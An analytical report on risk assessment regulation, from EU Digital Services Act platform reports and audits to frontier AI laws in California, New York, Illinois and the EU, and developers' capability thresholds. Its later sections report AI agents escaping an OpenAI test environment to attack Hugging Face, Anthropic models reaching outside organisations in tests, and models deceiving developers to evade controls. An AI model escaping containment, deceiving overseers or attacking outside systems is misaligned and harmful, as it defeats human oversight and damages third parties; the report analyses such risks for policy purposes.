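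Counting posts can also hide the effect of the recommender system. If the system recommends the 1,000 remaining posts more than others, they might make up 0.1% of posts but 1% of views. The share of views is usually a better measure of the harm and, unlike the share of posts, it changes when engineers adjust the recommendations.

Snapchat's report was the best of the group on sampling, with a margin of error of 5%. The sample size this requires depends on whether the 5% means percentage points or a share of the rate being measured. A margin of five percentage points requires a random sample of about 385 posts. If one post in a thousand involved grooming, such a sample would most likely contain none. Estimating that rate to within 5% of its value would require about 1.5 million posts. Random sampling suits common problems, but for rare ones platforms also need targeted searches or user reports.

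Timing causes similar problems. In its 2026 assessment, Meta cited evidence from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita that almost 60 fraudulent pages had bought more than 570 advertisements, which received nearly a million views. Almost half of the advertisements ran for four hours or less. If staff checked live advertisements once a day, they would have about a one in six chance of catching one that ran for four hours. Sampling from a complete archive of advertisements would avoid this problem.

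### Two platforms and one election

The European Parliament elections of June 2024 make it possible to compare two platforms' treatment of the same event. Tessa and colleagues sorted the eight platforms into three groups according to how much the elections affected their risk assessments and countermeasures. Pinterest and LinkedIn were in the lowest group, Snapchat, TikTok and X in the middle, and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube in the highest. The table compares TikTok and Facebook, with the information on sampling from Sekwenz and colleagues:

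| | TikTok | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Way of reporting risk | Its own | Meta's, shared with Instagram |
| Reach in the EU | Very large | Very large |
| Political content in 2024 | Severely limited, with no political advertising | Widely allowed, including political advertising |
| Controls | New automatic measures for the elections | More measures than TikTok, within Meta's wider risk management |
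| Sampling | Top-rated videos and important events | "Continuous testing" |
| Researchers' grouping | Middle | Highest |

The groups suggest that elections were a smaller risk for TikTok than for Facebook, but Facebook's place in the highest group reflects its high inherent risk, while TikTok's limits on political content are controls. Any low risk at TikTok would therefore be what Black and Baldwin call a net low risk, which depends on the limits working. Pinterest and LinkedIn claimed something closer to an intrinsically low risk, saying that their users do not come for politics. They could support this claim by publishing the share of views that go to political posts.

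TikTok's ban on paid political advertising does little against accounts that post for free. *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* (Quaritsch, 2026) reports that Romanian intelligence services uncovered a coordinated campaign of more than 25,000 TikTok accounts around the presidential election of November 2024. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round.

To test whether the assessments reflected what platforms did, Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024 in a public database where platforms must record their moderation decisions. The platforms had reported special measures for the elections, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring, but the researchers found no significant change in the number or speed of removals, apart from some delayed action by LinkedIn against misleading comments about the elections.

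This is only weak evidence of inaction, because some measures, such as directing users to official voting information, produce no removals, and the database's categories may be too broad to reveal a change. There may also have been little to remove. Some of the records are unreliable. X reported doing 99% of its moderation manually and without delay, although most of it concerned deepfakes, which are very hard to find by hand. Quaritsch concludes from the Romanian, German and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 that outsiders still know too little about what happens on platforms to judge whether the countermeasures are sufficient.

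### What the auditors tested

An auditor under the DSA must give a "reasonable level of assurance" and justify its sample sizes. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook, Instagram, Google, Apple, Pinterest and Snapchat in the first round. In an example from its reports, EY tests 25 cases if there are more than 250 in total, and at least 15 more if it finds an exception. It checks whether each case has the required feature, such as a correct reply to a user's complaint.

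If all 25 cases are in order, EY can be 95% confident that the control fails less than about 11% of the time. A control that fails in 5% of cases has a 28% chance of showing no failures in the sample. This test may be good enough for a control on late replies to complaints, but not for one on reports of child abuse.

Other auditors disclosed less. Deloitte used both statistical samples and its own judgement but didn't explain when it used each. One of its tests for the fashion retailer Zalando covered 16 notices. KPMG drew random samples and made them larger for riskier controls, but according to Sekwenz and colleagues, it gave less detail on its sampling than EY did. The same audit opinion from two firms may therefore rest on different amounts of testing.

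Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors examine samples of actual content, with at least two people classifying each item separately. The auditors would measure how often the classifications agree, and a team of experts would resolve disagreements. Each post would then serve as a small shared-case test. This method would also test the risk itself, whereas checking 25 replies to complaints only tests whether staff follow a procedure.

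In the newest round, many auditors declined to judge the subjects that regulators were investigating. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), published on 1 December before all the reports were out, gives two examples. KPMG did not assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left out seven potential risks at the clothing marketplace Shein, partly because it could not obtain all the relevant information about the Commission's confidential proceedings.

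An auditor has good reason not to pre-empt a regulator with better information. But regulators investigate where they suspect a problem, so the audits contain no opinion on the subjects where readers most need one. KPMG could still have reported what it tested and found without judging compliance. Readers who count an audit's negative findings should count the subjects without an opinion separately. Otherwise, a platform under investigation may look better than one that nobody suspects.

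Auditors sometimes contradict the platform. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Researchers can test whether age checks drive visitors to less safe sites, because some countries and American states have required them.

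The online marketplace AliExpress rated its risk of fraud as "very low". FTI found that the company had not demonstrated that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. Fraud and counterfeiting overlap, because a customer who pays for a genuine product and receives a fake has been cheated.

### How the Commission uses the assessments

The European Commission first fined a platform for a poor risk assessment on 28 May 2026, when it fined Temu, a Chinese marketplace, €200 million. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service. It also had not properly assessed whether its recommender system and its payments to influencers helped to spread illegal products.

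*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the Commission's own evidence. An independent organisation bought products from Temu as an ordinary customer would. A "very high percentage" of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks. Records from customs and market inspectors were consistent with these results.

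These results show that Temu underestimated the risk in the product categories tested. They cannot be used to estimate the share of all products on Temu that are illegal, because the testers chose particular types of product. Temu could have run the same test cheaply itself, and an unfavorable result would have given it grounds for a higher risk rating. The company called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

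On 20 July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the DSA so far. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that AliExpress judged its moderation by a single number that did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared or came back in similar forms. Sellers could avoid checks by putting goods in the wrong category, and many illegal products stayed online for weeks after the company detected them. AliExpress disputes the size of the fine and says the Commission ignored a sound framework for managing risk.

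A single number can mislead. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 illegal listings, detects 1,000 and removes 990 of those. It can truthfully report that it removes 99% of the illegal listings it finds, although 9,010 remain. Test purchases or a random sample of live listings would show the gap. TikTok's 2026 report has a similar weakness. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear how many other AI-generated videos went unlabelled.

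The decisions have led at least to promises of change. In October the Commission accepted a plan that commits Temu to analysing the risks of its own platform and using "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. Repeating the test purchases afterwards would be the best way to find out whether its products have become safer.

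The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, welcomes this approach. Its review of the Commission's actions, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), argues that platforms can no longer rely on opaque internal judgements. It cites the preliminary findings against Meta, in which the Commission called the company's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary" and said Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence on how many young children use its services. These findings are accusations that Meta can still answer, so the Temu and AliExpress decisions are firmer support for the group's argument.

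These cases partly establish how a platform should assess its risks. It needs evidence about its own service, has to examine its recommender system, and should not ignore outside research. X's 2026 assessment might not meet the first requirement. It treated sexual images of people made without their consent mainly as a risk from material that people make elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images. The cases do not establish a common scale, so one platform may still rate a risk "low" that another would rate "medium".

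### Comparing one year with the next

Scott and Jahangir found that even comparing a platform's risk assessment with its own earlier ones became harder in 2026. Meta changed how it ranks risks and merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one, which cut the number of pages by 45%. TikTok, Bing, Shein, Pornhub and XVideos also changed their measures.

If a platform changes its method in the same year that a rating falls from high to medium, a reader cannot tell whether the service became safer. The new method may well be better, and a platform should fix any flaw it finds. As with AMLA's common score, the remedy is to recalculate the previous year's result with the new method. If that result would also have been medium, the change in method accounts for the whole fall.

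### Britain's common process

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the regulator, Ofcom, a larger part in designing the assessment. It covers services of all sizes on which users can share content, as well as search engines. Each must assess the risk of illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. Ofcom's guidance on illegal content sets out four steps:

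1. The service identifies the kinds of illegal content it has to assess, such as terrorism, grooming and fraud. It also consults Ofcom's risk profiles, which list features of services and the harms that tend to accompany them. Direct messaging, for example, makes grooming easier.
2. It assesses the likelihood and impact of each kind and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high.
3. It decides what measures to take, puts them in place and records the results.
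4. It reports the results internally, and reviews and updates the assessment.

The first assessments of illegal content were due in March 2025, and Ofcom asked several services for their records. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests, including one for the board's risk assessment. The Act does not require a yearly independent audit, so Ofcom has to do most of the checking itself.

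Ofcom's common process removes some of the differences found in the EU. Every service rates the same kinds of illegal content on the same four levels, so Ofcom can quickly find services that have direct messaging and many young users but rate their risk of grooming as low. That rating may be right, but the service has to explain how it differs from the risk profile. Under the DSA, a reader may first have to work out whether the platform assessed grooming separately.

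But two services can follow all four steps and still apply "medium" differently, because one relies on user complaints and the other on random samples. A service with a poor complaints system would receive few complaints and might therefore rate itself as safer. The ratings also affect what services are expected to do, since Ofcom's codes recommend more measures for those with a medium or high risk of several kinds of harm. A service can therefore save money by rating its risk lower, as a bank can with an internal model.

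Most of the British records are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them as Sekwenz and colleagues compared the European reports. Ofcom could instead ask twenty services to rate the risk of grooming on the same invented platform. If the ratings ranged from low to high, this would show that services use different methods to assign the same labels, a difference that readers can at least see in the European reports.

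## What AI law requires developers to assess and what it leaves open

Ofcom gives every online service the same list of harms and the same four ratings. The laws on frontier AI prescribe less, although they deal with much larger harms, most of which have never happened. These laws grew out of promises developers had already made to governments.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. But each company chose its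 own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for ignoring them.

### California's SB 53

California made the promise a legal duty through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. While SB 53 was before the legislature, a California Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

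SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

These developers must address "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

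The definition specifies how severe an incident must be, but not how probable. One developer may consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident material, while another may ignore anything below 1 in 100. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. If a model carried out 100 separate thefts of $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

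According to the legislature's digest of the bill, published by CalMatters, a large developer must write, implement and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" a list of subjects. They include:

- its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it tests whether a model has reached them;
- its safeguards, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
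- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased models;
- the risks of using its own models internally.

The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. It normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the published framework.

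The law does not prescribe a test, a scale or an acceptable level of risk. No one has to approve the framework, whereas HSE had to accept an oil company's safety case. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, which may show that a developer considered a risk, but a reader cannot trace a rating to the test results without seeing those results.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a March 2026 amendment replaced the Act's original definition of a large developer with California's $500 million threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk now follows California's too, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

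Who runs the scheme may be the more important difference. According to Davis Polk, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and enforce parts of it, alongside the attorney general. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can also make rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience of reading firms' own risk assessments. If developers' first frameworks are too vague to compare, New York could respond through rules, without passing another law.

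Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act follows the other two laws in many respects, but it also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, interprets the framework and audit duties as starting a year later.

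Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. This saves a developer from needing separate compliance processes for each state, but it does not make different developers' assessments comparable, because two developers can comply with all three laws while using different thresholds and tests.

### The European duty to assess and mitigate

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses such a risk, whatever the developer's revenue.

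The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the risk must be able to spread widely. This definition covers harms that SB 53 leaves out, such as damage to fundamental rights, but it sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

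Article 55 requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Unlike the American laws, the article requires the developer to reduce the risks regardless of what it has committed to in its own policy. But the article does not specify how to assess them. The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill this gap. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

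### The method in the EU's Code

The Code's Safety and Security chapter comes closer to a common method than anything in the American laws. A signatory works through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess and mitigate risks, when it will run extra tests during a model's development, and who is responsible. It must give the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, largely unredacted access to the framework.
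2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
3. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, describing how the harm could happen, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
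4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has set itself, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk enough.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong.

Some of these requirements produce usable evidence. The model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reviewers can use these to spot a test that was too easy or wrongly marked, though five samples are too few to establish how often a model gives dangerous answers. The developer must also name the conditions that would overturn its conclusion, which gives the AI Office something definite to check later.

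For the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above what the model has already reached, so that the developer still has a decision to make when its next model is more dangerous.

Even so, two signatories can follow every step with the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both define a measurable tier of capability for biological weapons. A model reaches Developer A's tier if it doubles the share of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory task. It reaches Developer B's tier if it beats experts in a written examination. The model raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 15% and scores 95% in the examination, where experts average 80%. It has reached B's tier but not A's, so only B has to apply the corresponding safeguards.

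The Code calls for "appropriate" tiers and an "appropriate" safety margin, but leaves the developer to argue that its own are appropriate. A developer may also express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix of likelihood and severity, or as a probability distribution. An estimate of "moderate" cannot be compared with one of "3% a year". Cox showed that a matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order.

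The Code uses "state-of-the-art" to describe methods that go beyond ordinary good practice. A developer that skipped a well-known technique for drawing out a model's full abilities would struggle to defend its tests. But the leading developers do much of the research on such tests, so their methods help set the standard. Where research is new, as with manipulation, even the best available test may be poor.

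A signatory must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory searched early and could not find anyone adequately qualified. The second exception is reasonable, because few people can test for nuclear or biological dangers. But the developer judges who is qualified, and a more demanding definition makes the exception easier to claim.

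### The four laws compared

| | Fixed by law | Left to the developer | Checked by | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The size of a catastrophe; the subjects of the framework; reports on new models and incidents | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, level of detail | The attorney general, afterwards; the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
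| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Much the same, unless new rules say otherwise | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Much the same | An independent auditor that the developer hires; the state | Civil penalties |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Duties to evaluate, assess and mitigate; for signatories, four compulsory risks and the contents of the framework and model report | Risk tiers, safety margins, form of the estimates, most of the choice of methods | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

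For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Allegations and a lawsuit in California

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards required by its own framework. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, and the group read the framework as requiring protection against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work independently for long periods. No SB 53 penalty seems to have followed.

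A much more serious incident in July 2026 exposed gaps in the law. AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. Under the Act, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could easily argue that an attack on one company does not demonstrate such a risk.

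In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance in its title, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and its isolated test environments. Internal policies are not necessarily part of the published framework, so failing to comply with them would not necessarily violate SB 53.

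The Unfair Competition Law allows much smaller fines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 of them public. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each misled customer as a violation. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

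The case also tests who can obtain evidence. The attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesman says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company has worked constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

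### Requests for information in Europe

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. None of the three American laws gives a regulator this power as explicitly.

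The EU AI Office sent requests for safety information to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office acted after it found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

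The companies may have a legal defence. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but holds that they start to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

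A developer has to assess the risk of an escape before it happens, but on the official's account the duty to do so begins only once the model has escaped. The Commission could instead rely on Article 55's reference to risks from a model's development, but it would then have to explain how that fits with the exemption. SB 53 is clearer because it requires a framework to cover internal use, although it lets the developer decide what to promise in it.

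### Why a vague policy is safer for the firm

A law that punishes firms for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer's framework contains 40 specific promises, such as "an outside team will spend 100 hours attacking the model before release", and staff have a 2% chance of breaking each one in a given year, through haste or oversight. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. A rival that makes only five checkable promises, and otherwise promises "appropriate measures", has a 10% chance at the same rate. The first developer is much more likely to break the law, even though it may well be the safer company.

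In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out its plan only if the expected penalty for not doing so is large enough. Under SB 53, the firm partly controls that penalty because it writes the promises it is judged against. Massachusetts avoided this problem by not requiring firms to carry out their toxics plans, so they had no legal reason to leave out ambitious ideas.

The fines alone seem too small to have much effect. With 40 promises, the developer expects 0.8 breaches a year, which would cost at most $800,000, or 0.16% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. But a breach also brings bad publicity, and plaintiffs can use it in lawsuits. The California complaint cites OpenAI's public assurances as evidence that the company misled people. A lawyer reviewing the next framework would probably suggest replacing "we monitor all test runs" with "we take a risk-based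 approach to monitoring".

Lawmakers can respond by setting minimum content. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, but a developer can cover a subject in one empty sentence. The Code's requirement of measurable tiers is harder to satisfy with general language. A direct duty works better still where legislators know what they want developers to do. If California required developers to monitor all models in testing, as OpenAI proposed, no developer could avoid the duty by leaving it out of its framework.

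Rules on changing the policy address the risk that a developer will weaken a promise just before it would otherwise break it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could relax a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the change at the end of the month. A waiting period for changes that weaken the framework would prevent this. Developers would object that they need to correct bad thresholds quickly, but the waiting period need not apply to changes that make a threshold stricter.

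Vague frameworks are less useful to developers under the EU's AI Act, because Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate the risks whatever their frameworks say. An empty framework does not protect a company that neglected those risks. The AI Office can also ask why a risk tier is appropriate, but the value of asking depends on whether its staff understand the tests well enough to reject a poor answer from the people who designed them.

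Regulators could also borrow a rule from insurance law, under which courts generally read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. If regulators read ambiguous safety frameworks against the developer, it could no longer benefit from claiming that its own wording was unclear. But the rule would apply only to ambiguous promises, and a developer could avoid it by making no promise at all, so regulators would also need to set minimum content for the frameworks.

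## Setting thresholds in a frontier AI safety framework

A safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will add safeguards before releasing it, or will stop developing it. Developers call the level of ability that triggers the promise a capability threshold. The law largely lets developers set these thresholds themselves, so two developers can get the same test results for the same model and still have to take different precautions.

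Four frameworks show how much firms' promises differ: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026).

### Which risks to include

All four developers set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but they disagree about other risks. All except Anthropic have a separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Google DeepMind added manipulation of people five months later, in September.

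OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he pointed to OpenAI's earlier "Critical" level for persuasion, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model could surely do severe harm. OpenAI's argument is more plausible for weaker models, whose effect on any one person is small.

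Manipulation still appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with the law. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. It therefore matters which document a promise comes from, because a company can weaken its voluntary policy without changing the one a regulator enforces.

### Describing the path to harm

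The developer next has to describe how a model could lead to a disaster. This description, called a threat model, determines which abilities are worth testing. Suppose a novice has to complete four steps to carry out an attack, with chances of success of 50%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2%. A model that raises the second step from 20% to 60% triples the total to 3.6%. A model that adds the same 40 percentage points to the first step, raising it from 50% to 90%, increases the total to only about 2.2%. A developer that tests only for help with the first step could therefore miss the more dangerous model.

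Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for models that help someone "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while OpenAI's mentions only creating one. OpenAI's wording therefore covers a model that helps with production but not release, whereas Anthropic could argue that its own does not.

### Four thresholds for the same model

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes known biological threats from novel ones. A model might, for example, help a novice reproduce a known weapon but give experts no useful help in creating a new one.

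Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. The imagined model reaches the lower threshold if the weapon it helps with is dangerous enough.

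OpenAI's "High" level covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating "known biological or chemical threats", and the hypothetical model falls at this level. The "Critical" level includes models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by the harm that would follow. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for these weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The imagined model might not, if novices had little chance of succeeding even with its help. (Anyone relying on this wording should check it against version 3.1.)

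Meta also derives its thresholds from outcomes. Its earlier *Frontier AI Framework*, version 1.1, listed catastrophic outcomes, including the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to such an outcome, and "high" if it gave significant help but did not enable the whole scenario. The imagined model could fall into either category, depending on how much of the work it did. Meta's 2026 framework replaced this text but still bases its thresholds on outcomes.

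The type of weapon matters too. If the known weapon were a poison that could kill ten people, the model would still meet the literal wording of OpenAI's High level. It would probably not reach Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's threshold, because ten deaths are neither "catastrophic" nor "severe" as these companies use the words. OpenAI could reply that its whole framework concerns severe harm, but the threshold would then depend on a definition elsewhere in the document.

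### Compared with what?

"Counterfactual assistance" means help beyond what people would have had anyway, so a developer has to choose a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's example is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's word "uniquely" implies a comparison with whatever else is available now.

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a risk assessment. Suppose a novice's chance of making a certain weapon is 2% with the tools of 2021, 10% with the models that rivals have already released, and 11% with a new model. The new model adds 9 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 1 compared with rivals' models. If ten developers in turn each released a model that added 1 point, the chance would rise by 10 points even though no single release looked important.

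A fixed baseline prevents this gradual drift, but it can demand expensive precautions that achieve little. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives the same help, blocking one more model protects hardly anybody. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had shifted, announce the change to its requirements, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

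Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. This is better than reporting only the risk a model adds, because readers can see when a small addition comes on top of a large total.

### How much margin to leave

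Models improve between tests, so a developer that waits until a model has clearly reached a threshold may act too late. The margin it needs below the threshold depends on how often it tests. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a set of dangerous tasks, and a model's score rises by 10 percentage points each time its effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) doubles. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, or two doublings, the score can rise by 20 points between tests, so the developer has to act at 30%.

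Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a sixfold buffer. In this example, that is about 2.6 doublings, so the developer would have to act at 24%. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing could not support a precise number. It asked instead for a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Outsiders could at least have checked whether Anthropic kept to the sixfold buffer, though the figure may well have been arbitrary.

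A weak test can underestimate a model's abilities by as much as the whole margin. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A developer that allowed only one attempt would greatly underestimate what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly.

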